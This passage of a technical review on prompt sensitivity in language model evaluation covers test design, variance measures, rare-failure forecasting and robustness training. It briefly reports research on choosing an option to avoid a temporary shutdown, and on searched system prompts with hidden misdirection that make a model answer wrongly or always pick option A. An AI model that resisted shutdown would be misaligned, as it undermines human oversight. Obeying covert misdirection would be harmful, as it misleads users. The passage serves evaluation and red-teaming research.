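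| 8 | Semicolon | All lower case | "A)" | Two |
| 9 | Semicolon | All upper case | "1)" | One |

Any two entries from different columns appear together in at least one row. Covering every such pair takes at least nine tests, because the separators and capitals alone form nine pairs and each test covers only one of them.

The savings grow with the number of factors. The 115,200 variants counted earlier include 24 orders of the options and 10 wordings of the instruction, so a pairwise design needs at least 24 × 10 = 240 tests, about one for every 480 variants.

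The guarantee covers only pairs, and the table never combines commas, upper case and "1)" labels, so it would miss a failure that needs all three. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that covering designs rest on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that testers usually supplement these designs with other methods, such as random tests, for this reason. Brittlebench combined changes only in pairs, so it can't show whether adding a third causes new failures.

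The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. In the planet question, the order of the options may matter only because it changes the position of the correct one. Replacing the 24 orders with four positions lowers the minimum from 240 tests to 60. But the tests might then not include every order, so they could miss a failure caused by the order of the wrong options.

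### Estimating accuracy over many prompts

A developer can't tell how a model will do for a typical user from its best format or a list of covered pairs. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing models by summary statistics over many prompts, such as average accuracy. It found only weak to moderate agreement between model rankings from different prompts, according to *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The data published with *State of What Art?* include up to 259 prompts per task for 16 models. DOVE (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), another large dataset of model predictions under different prompts, covers changes to the layout and instructions but not word-level changes or paraphrases, according to Romanou and colleagues.

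Running every prompt on every question is expensive. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate the results from a small sample. It borrows a model from educational testing, where researchers estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ measures how well a prompt template works, and β measures how hard a question is. With a template at θ = 0.5, the model has an 82% chance of answering an easy question (β = −1) correctly and a 38% chance on a hard one (β = 1). With a template at θ = 0, the chances are 73% and 27%.

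PromptEval spreads its runs evenly over templates and questions, estimates θ and β from the results, and uses them to predict the results for the untested combinations. Suppose a model answers 15 of 20 questions correctly with one template, and PromptEval predicts an average of 70% on the other 80. The template's estimated accuracy is then (15 + 56) / 100 = 71%. Some versions also use features of the template, such as the number of colons, so that results for one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

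The output is a distribution of accuracy across templates. The median describes accuracy with a typical prompt, and the 5th percentile describes the low accuracy an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution over 100 templates with about as many runs as testing two templates in full. The median was often accurate after only 200 runs on a subject, less than 1% of the runs needed to test all the templates in full. The extremes needed more runs, which is a drawback when testing for brittleness.

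The formula also assumes that a better template is better on every question. It can't represent two templates that score equally but fail on different questions, so it estimates how average accuracy varies but not how many individual answers flip.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open-weight models on MMLU with all 100 templates. For most models, the average spread within a subject was around 10 points. When they averaged the scores over all 57 subjects, the spreads were much smaller, and Llama 3 70B came first with every template.

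Chance could account for some of this contrast. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average. Suppose that no template is better overall, and that on a fifth of the questions each template is equally likely to produce a right or wrong answer. Accuracy within one subject would then have a standard deviation of 1.4 points across templates, and the best and worst of 100 templates would typically differ by about 7 points. Over all 14,000 questions, they would differ by only about 1 point. A large spread on a small test therefore shows that answers change with the template, but not that one template is better than another.

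LLM judges are also sensitive to how their prompts are worded. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge four models of similar ability using 100 differently worded prompts, and the ranking of the four changed for 36% of the prompts. When an LLM judge scores answers by meaning, its scores therefore need to be checked, for example against human labels or with several judge prompts.

### Separating question difficulty from variants

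A small example with four questions and four variants shows how different measures summarize the same results. A 1 means a correct answer.

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

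Mean accuracy is 9/16, or 56%. Accuracy on the best variant is 75%. Worst-case accuracy is 25%, because the model answers only question 1 correctly under every variant.

To separate difficulty from brittleness, let Y be one of the 16 results, q the average for its question and m the overall average. Then

Y − m = (q − m) + (Y − q)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because q − m is the same for all variants of a question while the values of Y − q add up to zero. Averaging over all 16 results therefore leaves

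total variance = average of (q − m)² + average of (Y − q)²

The first term on the right measures variation in question difficulty, and the second measures the effect of the variants. When each result is 0 or 1, the total variance is m(1 − m), or 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The variance within a question is q(1 − q), which is 0 for questions 1 and 4, 0.1875 for question 2 and 0.25 for question 3. The average across the four questions is 0.109, so variants account for 0.109 / 0.246 = 44% of the total.

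Little of that 44% comes from one variant being better overall. The variance of the four column averages is 0.012, about 5% of the total. The other 40% comes from variants having different effects on different questions, which the PromptEval formula leaves out.

Romanou and colleagues added up these variances for each model over the six multiple-choice benchmarks in Brittlebench. Variants accounted for roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

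These shares are upper bounds because, with a single run per prompt, they include chance variation. In the worst case, a model that answers at random, with a 50% chance of being right under every variant, would seem extremely brittle. Averaging five runs per variant would cut the variance due to chance to a fifth, and the differences between runs could be used to estimate what remains.

A share also doesn't measure how many answers change. In this invented comparison of two models on 100 questions, a question is unstable if the model gets it right on half of its variants and wrong on the other half.

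| | Always correct | Always wrong | Unstable | Share due to variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 98 | 0 | 2 | 51% |
| Weak model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10% |

The weak model has five times as many unstable questions, but prompt changes account for a much smaller share of its variance because its questions vary so much in difficulty. Brittlebench's "half of the variance" therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers flip, and a higher share doesn't mean that users would notice problems more often.

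Prompt variants accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA, which leaves sensitivity to the prompt as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA's questions are much harder, so uncertainty about the answer may explain more there.

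### What each measure reveals and hides

All the measures so far need correct answers. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose one that doesn't. Sensitivity is the entropy of a model's answers to different variants of a question, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

sensitivity = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln C

Here p is the share of variants that receive a given answer and C is the number of possible answers.

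Suppose the four questions in the example ask a model to label customer messages as complaints, requests, praise or spam, and all four messages are complaints. The model labels message 2 a complaint three times and a request once, so the sensitivity for that message is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) / ln 4 = 0.41. The model mislabels message 4 every time, and if it calls the message a request twice and praise twice, the sensitivity is 0.50, even though the message's scores in the table of 1s and 0s are all 0.

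Errica and colleagues' other measure, consistency, compares two messages that belong in the same category:

consistency = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between their answer shares)

If the model labels message 3 a complaint twice and a request twice, its shares are 50% and 50%, compared with 75% and 25% for message 2. The consistency between the two messages is 1 − ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75.

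The next table shows the measures for the whole example. The flip rate here is the share of pairs of variants of the same question in which the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. Each question has six pairs, for 24 in all. The model gets one right and the other wrong in three of the pairs for question 2 and four of the pairs for question 3.

| Measure | Value | What it reveals | What it hides |
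|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 56% | Expected score if users choose each variant equally often | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Spread | 25 points | How far the choice of variant can move a score | Variants with equal scores that fail on different questions |
| Flip rate | 29% | How often correctness depends on the variant | Whether a change helps or harms, and changes between wrong answers |
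| Worst-case accuracy | 25% | Share of questions correct under every tested variant | Whether a failed question failed once or every time |
| Share of variance | 44% | Balance between variants and question difficulty | How many answers change |
| Sensitivity | 0.35 | Any change of answer, even without a known correct one | Whether the answers are right |
| Consistency | 0.46 | Whether messages in one category receive similar labels | Which variant caused which label |

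Spread can miss changes on individual questions. Variants 2 and 4 both score 50%, so a test with only those two would have a spread of zero, although questions 2 and 3 both flip between correct and incorrect. Like spread, worst-case accuracy depends on the number of variants, so a score of 25% over four variants isn't comparable with a score over 40.

Errica and colleagues suggest using sensitivity and consistency together. If both are high, they conclude that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout a category, so a developer should work on the prompt. If sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the problem may lie in the model. The consistency formula doesn't fully support this interpretation, because it ignores which variant produced which answer. If a model gives one message the wrong label under variants 1 and 2, and gives another message in the same category that same wrong label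 under variants 3 and 4, their consistency is 1 even though no variant causes a mistake on both.

A model can score well on either measure and still be inaccurate. A program that always gives the same label has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1. Errica and colleagues found a milder case when they tested four models from 2023 and 2024 with 30 rewordings of each task description. On one three-way classification task, adding a worked example for each category cut the sensitivity of Mixtral 8x7B from 0.203 to 0.017, but its F1 score, which is close to accuracy here, fell from 0.672 to 0.652.

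Sensitivity is most useful for finding questions to examine more closely. One dataset asked models to classify questions by the type of answer they require. The ten questions on which Llama 3 70B was most sensitive all asked about dates, such as "When is the summer solstice?" Errica and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates belong in the category "Number". Across the 30 rewordings, the share of correct labels for those ten questions rose from 51% to 86%. They measured the gain on the same questions that had suggested the fix, so it may be smaller on others. The gain also shows that part of the measured sensitivity came from the original prompt, which left the category for dates unclear. A more stable model would still have lacked that information.

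## Searching for the worst variants and estimating rare failures

A controlled test finds only the failures among the variants it includes. Suppose one variant in 1,000 makes a model fail. The chance that 50 random variants include at least one of these is

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

If one variant in 1,000 fails, the rule of three says a tester needs about 3,000 random variants for a 95% chance of finding a failure. The planet question has 115,200 variants with no spelling mistakes, so about 115 of them would fail, but a test of 50 would usually find none. A random sample therefore tends to make the worst case look better than it is.

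### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested seven models on a small set of everyday chatbot requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's reply was better, so 50% means the two were equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest and highest scores among the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each over all requests.

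They also calculated what they would have found with fewer wordings. These are the results for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023.

| Wordings per request | Worst score | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18% | 29.18% | 0 |
| 2 | 21.01% | 37.34% | 16.33 |
| 4 | 15.40% | 45.17% | 29.77 |
| 8 | 11.19% | 52.18% | 40.99 |
| 11 | 9.38% | 54.86% | 45.48 |

Testing eleven wordings did not find the lowest possible score. The worst score fell by 4.2 points when the number of wordings rose from four to eight, and by 4.0 when it rose from five to ten. Cao and colleagues nevertheless consider ten paraphrases enough because the scores level off.

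The gap of 45.48 points isn't comparable with the spreads reported for separators, because it is a difference in win rates rather than accuracy, and the best and worst wordings are chosen separately for each request. Some of the gap may also be noise, since scores can differ even across eleven runs of an identical prompt.

One remedy was to average the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings at each step, so that every wording led to the same reply. Llama 2 70B then scored 31.36%, slightly above its usual average of 29.18%, but the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 23.97% to 17.26%. The method also takes several times as much computation.

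### Guided search

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose what to test next, as FormatSpread does with prompt layouts. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that have nothing to do with the task but still change the score. System prompts are the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

1. A generator model, Qwen3.5 27B, writes 24 prompts, with instructions to avoid anything related to the task.
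2. A filter rejects any prompt with a forbidden word, such as "equation" for a mathematics benchmark.
3. The target model answers questions with known answers under each remaining prompt.
4. The generator writes 24 variations on the five best prompts, which go through the same filter and test. This step happens three times.
5. A separate validation set decides between the best candidates, and a test set that played no part in the search gives the final score.

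Each search covers about 96 prompts and needs only the target model's replies, not its internal values. The experiments ran on a single GPU. Accuracy guides the search, so the main requirement is a set of questions with known answers.

The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The standard methods are general instructions, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. PromptWizard is a program that optimizes a prompt for a particular task.

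| Model | Best standard method | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.84% | 39.61% | 42.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.91% | 34.12% | 37.70% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.40% | 58.13% | 57.77% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 60.07% | 67.99% | 73.24% |

The gain for the largest model may have little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 27B scored between 47% and 83% with the standard methods and 92% with the unrelated prompts. GSM8K problems are simple, so the standard prompts may have led to replies that ended too early or that the scoring program couldn't read. The gain also doesn't seem to depend much on what the prompts mean. Batorski and colleagues searched for gibberish prompts that kept only a few English words about how to answer, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 55.2% on GPQA with these and 54.4% with readable unrelated prompts.

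The researchers then reversed the goal and searched for prompts that produce wrong answers. Qwen3.5 27B normally gets about 95% of OpenbookQA right, but with these prompts it got 81% wrong. This is weak evidence of brittleness because they had told the generator to include hidden misdirection, such as treating the most likely option as a "trap". A prompt like that is a disguised instruction to answer wrongly, so it isn't an irrelevant change.

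The same problem affects their search for prompts that make a model always choose option A. Readable prompts on the theme of coming first made Qwen3.5 27B choose A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 57% for gibberish prompts.

The prompts also transferred poorly between models. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 37.8% with prompts found for OLMo 3 7B and 53.2% with prompts found for Qwen3.5 0.8B itself.

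### What a search result proves

A variant that fails on repeated runs shows that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it. A search may find one bad variant out of 115,200 in fewer than 100 tries because it uses each result to choose what to try next, while users may type that variant every day or never.

The result also needs to be tested on new questions, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck.

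A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three applies to inputs drawn at random from real use, and a search chooses its inputs differently. Even 100,000 tries without a failure may all have missed the inputs that cause one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter, and that it can miss behaviour by changing the wrong part of the prompt or getting stuck before it reaches the worst case.

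### Predicting which variants will fail

Testing would take much less work if the variants that cause failures could be identified in advance. Cao and colleagues first checked whether different models had trouble with the same wordings. The three Llama 2 models shared a worst wording on 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. With eleven wordings, chance would give about 0.8% and 9%.

They also compared complete rankings of the wordings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

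| Models | Kendall's W | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Three Llama 2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is 1 divided by the number of models. Random rankings would produce most of the agreement within families, which Cao and colleagues call moderate.

Information from inside the model didn't help much in predicting which wording would score better. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and a wording with higher perplexity was about as likely to score better as worse. A small network trained on Llama 2 7B's hidden states picked the better of two wordings about half the time. Asking models to choose between the best and the worst wording of a request worked little better, and the most successful model, Llama 2 70B, was right 59% of the time. If part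 of the difference in scores between wordings was noise, no predictor could have done very well.

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptSET, a much larger dataset for this problem. It has 11,469 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo generated nine variants of each question and answered all ten versions. The task is to predict, from the text of a version alone, whether the model would answer it correctly.

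The next table gives the share of correct predictions. Ranges span the results for the two answering models. The last row follows from the published precision and recall.

| Predictor | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on PromptSET | 66% | 53% |
| BERT-PE, built to predict how well a search query will work | 65–66% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for a forecast | 47–49% | 17% |
| Always predicting a wrong answer | 52–55% | 89% |

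On HotpotQA, the two models answered about 11% of the versions correctly, so always predicting failure beats every method in the table. Llama did badly because it nearly always predicted success. It predicted success for 94% of the versions that were answered correctly, but only about one in nine of its predictions of success was right.

Even good scores on this task wouldn't show that a method can predict flips. A model answers most variants of an easy question correctly and most variants of a hard one incorrectly, so a predictor can score well by recognizing hard questions. To show that it can predict flips, a method would have to pick out the variants that the model gets wrong when it otherwise answers the question correctly.

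Some PromptSET variants also change what the question asks. One rewrites "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" to ask for a "geographical location" instead of a city, although the expected answer is still Khartoum.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When a failure is too rare to appear in a test, near misses can still help estimate its risk. Jones and colleagues use the probability that a given prompt produces a failure, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that fails once in 200 replies will usually pass a single test, but repeated sampling reveals that it can fail. Their method uses a much smaller sample of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

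1. Draw a random sample from the prompts the model will receive.
2. Estimate the failure probability p of each prompt, either from many sampled replies or directly from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and note the share of prompts that score at least that high.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
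6. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which produces a straight line. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor.

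In this invented example, a sample of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the rest. The factor is 2/3.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |

A failure can also become likely across many prompts even when no single prompt is risky. If 10,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

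Most of the paper's tests concern deliberate misuse, but one uses ordinary system prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 of them for assistants with different personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. The same model then answered questions with two options, one of them undesirable, such as avoiding a temporary shutdown. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the system prompts to forecast the highest probability the model would give the undesirable option across 10,000 to 90,000 other system prompts.

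The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Developers need a forecast when no prompt in the small sample has made the undesirable option the more likely one. On those questions the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many system prompts would make the model choose the undesirable option. Their estimates were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. With an error that large, a developer still can't tell whether to expect 10 failures or 100.

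Extrapolation can fail because the line is based on only ten prompts, and a different sample can give a different slope. It can also miss failures with a different cause if none appear in the sample. If one prompt in 100,000 contains an under-trained token that always causes an error, 1,000 prompts will probably include none, and the near misses among them provide no information about that token. Extrapolation can also fail if future prompts differ from the sampled ones.

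The method also needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. With greedy decoding, repeated replies are normally all correct or all wrong, which leaves no near misses to measure, so a tester has to use random sampling or read the token probabilities. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation by at most a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to work for much larger deployments, but they didn't have the data to check.

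### Importance sampling and extrapolation from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler event, in which a particular token gets the highest logit after a random input. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To measure the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain random sampling to find most of the events even once.

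Importance sampling makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. It draws inputs from a new distribution and multiplies each hit by a weight:

weight = probability of the input in use / probability of the input in the test

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 uses semicolons, and a model fails on 20% of those and on no others. The true failure rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 random prompts would produce 0.2 failures on average. If half of the 1,000 test prompts use semicolons instead, about 100 will fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, which is the normal share of semicolon prompts divided by their share of the test. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which matches the true rate.

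The tester in this example knew that semicolons were the problem, but Wu and Hilton had to find promising inputs automatically. They tried two methods. The first used gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's logit and then, at each position, more often sampled the tokens that raise it. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs with a high target logit, which let it find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

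Both still have to find inputs that trigger the event, which can be impossible even when the event's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how likely that code is.

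Their main alternative therefore extrapolates from activations, the numbers inside the model. It records the final hidden state for many random inputs and splits each state into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, so 65,536 hidden states give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

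The method works if the two parts vary independently. Suppose the event requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs in one input in 1,000. The method then estimates that the event occurs in one input in a million. But the true rate is one in 1,000 if the unusual values always occur together, and zero if they never do.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Its gradient-based version did better on smaller models, and its random-walk version did better on larger ones. Extrapolation from activations was next best, and fitting a normal distribution to the gap between logits was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

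The way they scored the estimates affects this ranking. For a true probability p and an estimate q, they used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer estimating an unknown failure rate couldn't make that adjustment.

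*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without it, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events because it found no input that triggered them. Extrapolation from activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

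They also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The copies follow a distribution fitted to real activations, and some estimates were far too low where the fit was poor.

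When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method was the most accurate on two of the three models and about as accurate as the older extrapolation method on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation did best because it usually overestimated. A developer may prefer that bias if missing a failure would be worse than investigating false alarms.

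Both papers used the same three models, with one, two and four layers. Their inputs were mostly strings of independently drawn tokens, and each event was a single output token. A wrong answer to a word problem can take hundreds of tokens and many different forms, so the accuracy of these estimates doesn't carry over to the failures users encounter.

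## Training models to ignore irrelevant changes

Developers can add altered prompts to a model's training data, but they can't include every change users will make. The value of this training therefore depends on how well it generalizes to changes outside the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on multiple-choice questions whose options are separated by line breaks or commas. The following tests of that model go from easiest to hardest.

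| Test after training | Example |
|---|---|
| New question, familiar variant | An unfamiliar question with commas |
| New variant of a familiar kind | Semicolons between the options |
| New kind of change | A typo in the question |
| New task and new variants | Choosing the ending of a story, with unfamiliar instructions |

A model that improves only on inputs with commas has learned one more format. Training can close gaps that nobody listed in advance only if it also helps with kinds of changes it didn't include.

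### Many variants with the same answer

Augmentation means training on several variants of each example, all with the same correct answer. Instruction tuning trains a model on written tasks and good responses. It often includes augmentation by mixing templates, which are fixed wordings with slots for the question and the options.

Mixing templates didn't remove the problem. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models did substantially worse when the test instructions were phrased differently from those in the training data. Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same weakness.

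In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared several training methods on four base models with up to 8 billion parameters and no earlier instruction tuning. The training data came from 48 datasets, with tasks such as answering questions and summarizing articles. The 11 test datasets covered other tasks, including judging whether one sentence implies another, and had their own templates.

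Sadrieh checked the templates by hand and removed those that changed the task or that nobody could solve. In one removed template, the task was to name the kind of answer that "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" requires, and the correct reply was "other location". The main score, Rouge-L, measures how closely the word sequence of a reply matches the correct answer.

The next table gives the spread between the best and worst templates, in points out of 100, calculated from the published scores. Each cell shows the spread after training on one template per dataset, followed by the spread after training on an average of 5.3 templates in random order.

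| Model | Familiar tasks and templates | New tasks and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.1 → 6.2 | 36.2 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 → 6.2 | 23.6 → 22.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.2 → 7.0 | 25.5 → 19.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.4 → 18.3 | 27.7 → 28.3 |

Augmentation cut the spread by about two thirds in three of the models when the templates were familiar, but most of the spread remained with new tasks and templates. Average scores on the new tasks still rose by 1.4 to 4.1 points.

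Both the task and the templates change in the right-hand column, so it can't show which of them limited the benefit. Part of the spread also arises because some templates expect a differently worded answer, such as "true" instead of "yes". Among new templates that all expect the same reply, augmentation reduced the spread from 11.4 to 6.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 10.6 to 13.0 for Llama 3.2 1B.

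Adding templates helped less and less as their number grew, but no single template worked as well as the full mixture. The best template was also hard to choose, because it was the same for both small models on only about 30% of the datasets.

Training on more templates also means more training steps, which might explain the gains. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) tested this by training a single-template model for five passes over its data to match the number of steps. That model still did worse than the models trained on several templates.

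The two works disagree on how to arrange the templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable gains on the worst template by using only one template in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The thesis recommends random order, which gave the best average score on three of the four models. Its significance tests resampled the test questions but not the training runs, so training with another random seed might change the ranking of the methods.

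### Penalizing disagreement

Augmentation rewards the correct answer to each variant separately. Consistency training also penalizes a model for giving different outputs to variants of the same question:

loss = task loss + λ × divergence

The task loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common measure of divergence compares two output distributions, p and q, with their average, m:

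divergence = ½ × sum of p ln(p/m) + ½ × sum of q ln(q/m)

In this invented example, a question has two options, and the task loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct option) over two variants.

| Probability of the correct option | Task loss | Divergence | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 3.48 |
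| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A model that is wrong on both variants has no divergence between them. When the divergence penalty has a weight of 1, the task loss still makes this the worst result, but with a weight of 20 it scores better than getting only one variant right. Getting both right always scores best, so a large weight is dangerous for questions the model can't learn to answer.

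Sadrieh tested a consistency method called PPCL with a weight of 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had the highest worst-template score, 56.3 compared with 52.3 for shuffled templates. On both Qwen models, it scored lower on average than training on the first template alone.

The divergence shows where the method stopped working. These results are for Llama 3.2 1B, measured at the first token of the reply. The columns cover different tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

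| Training | Familiar tasks and templates | New tasks and templates |
|---|---|---|
| First template only | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| Shuffled templates | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

PPCL produced the most consistent outputs on familiar templates, but on new ones it did slightly worse than shuffling, which has no consistency penalty.

A contrastive method called CoIN instead trains the model to make its hidden states more similar for variants of one question and less similar for different questions. After CoIN training, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B were more similar between variants of a question than between different questions by 0.78. The difference was at most 0.02 after any other method. But Sadrieh measured this at the end of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its penalty. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, the difference was 0.21 for CoIN, below the 0.24 for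 shuffled templates.

Sadrieh then moved CoIN's penalty to the end of the prompt. The difference there rose to 0.61 in both small models, but the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen. Making hidden states more alike therefore isn't enough to improve the answers.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduces consistency penalties on attention weights and on activations in other parts of each layer. It targets problems such as persona attacks, in which the added text is meant to influence the model, so its results are only indirect evidence about harmless changes. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to directly reward agreement between variants.

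### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh also investigated why training on several templates doesn't work better. Each template produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. Some conflict is inevitable, and if the directions for five templates were random, at least two would conflict on about 94% of the parameters.

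Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES reduces this cancellation in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of each template's gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values and keeps the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the values with that sign.

If three templates give 3, 2 and −1 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 1.33. Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and uses 2.5.

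Sadrieh judged the result by how much the score on each question varied between templates. Averaging scores across a dataset hid, on average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst templates on individual questions.

Compared with shuffled templates, Prompt-TIES cut this variance from 0.114 to 0.067 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.124 to 0.056 in Qwen3 0.6B. The average score fell by 2.2 points in Llama and 0.7 in Qwen.

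The size of this improvement depends heavily on the scoring method. When Sadrieh instead scored the option the model gave the highest probability, the variance fell by only 8% in Llama and 2% in Qwen. Sadrieh argues that this method hides changes in written replies, which is a fair objection, but the large gain needs replication because it nearly disappears when scored this way.

A model's score on this measure can also improve when its errors become consistent. The measure includes only questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template, so it excludes an unstable question if training makes the model answer wrongly under every template. Sadrieh examined the six questions on which the model trained with shuffled templates was least consistent. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, and at least one of those answers was wrong.

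The method gave no clear advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Sadrieh suggests that merging gradients separately for each parameter doesn't suit LoRA.

### Learning from the majority answer

Consistency training can use the model's own majority answer in place of a correct answer. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 3B label each example under 4 to 15 templates. If more than half of the templates led to the same label, the researchers trained the model to give that label under all of them. A second penalty pulled uncertain outputs and minority outputs towards the most confident majority outputs.

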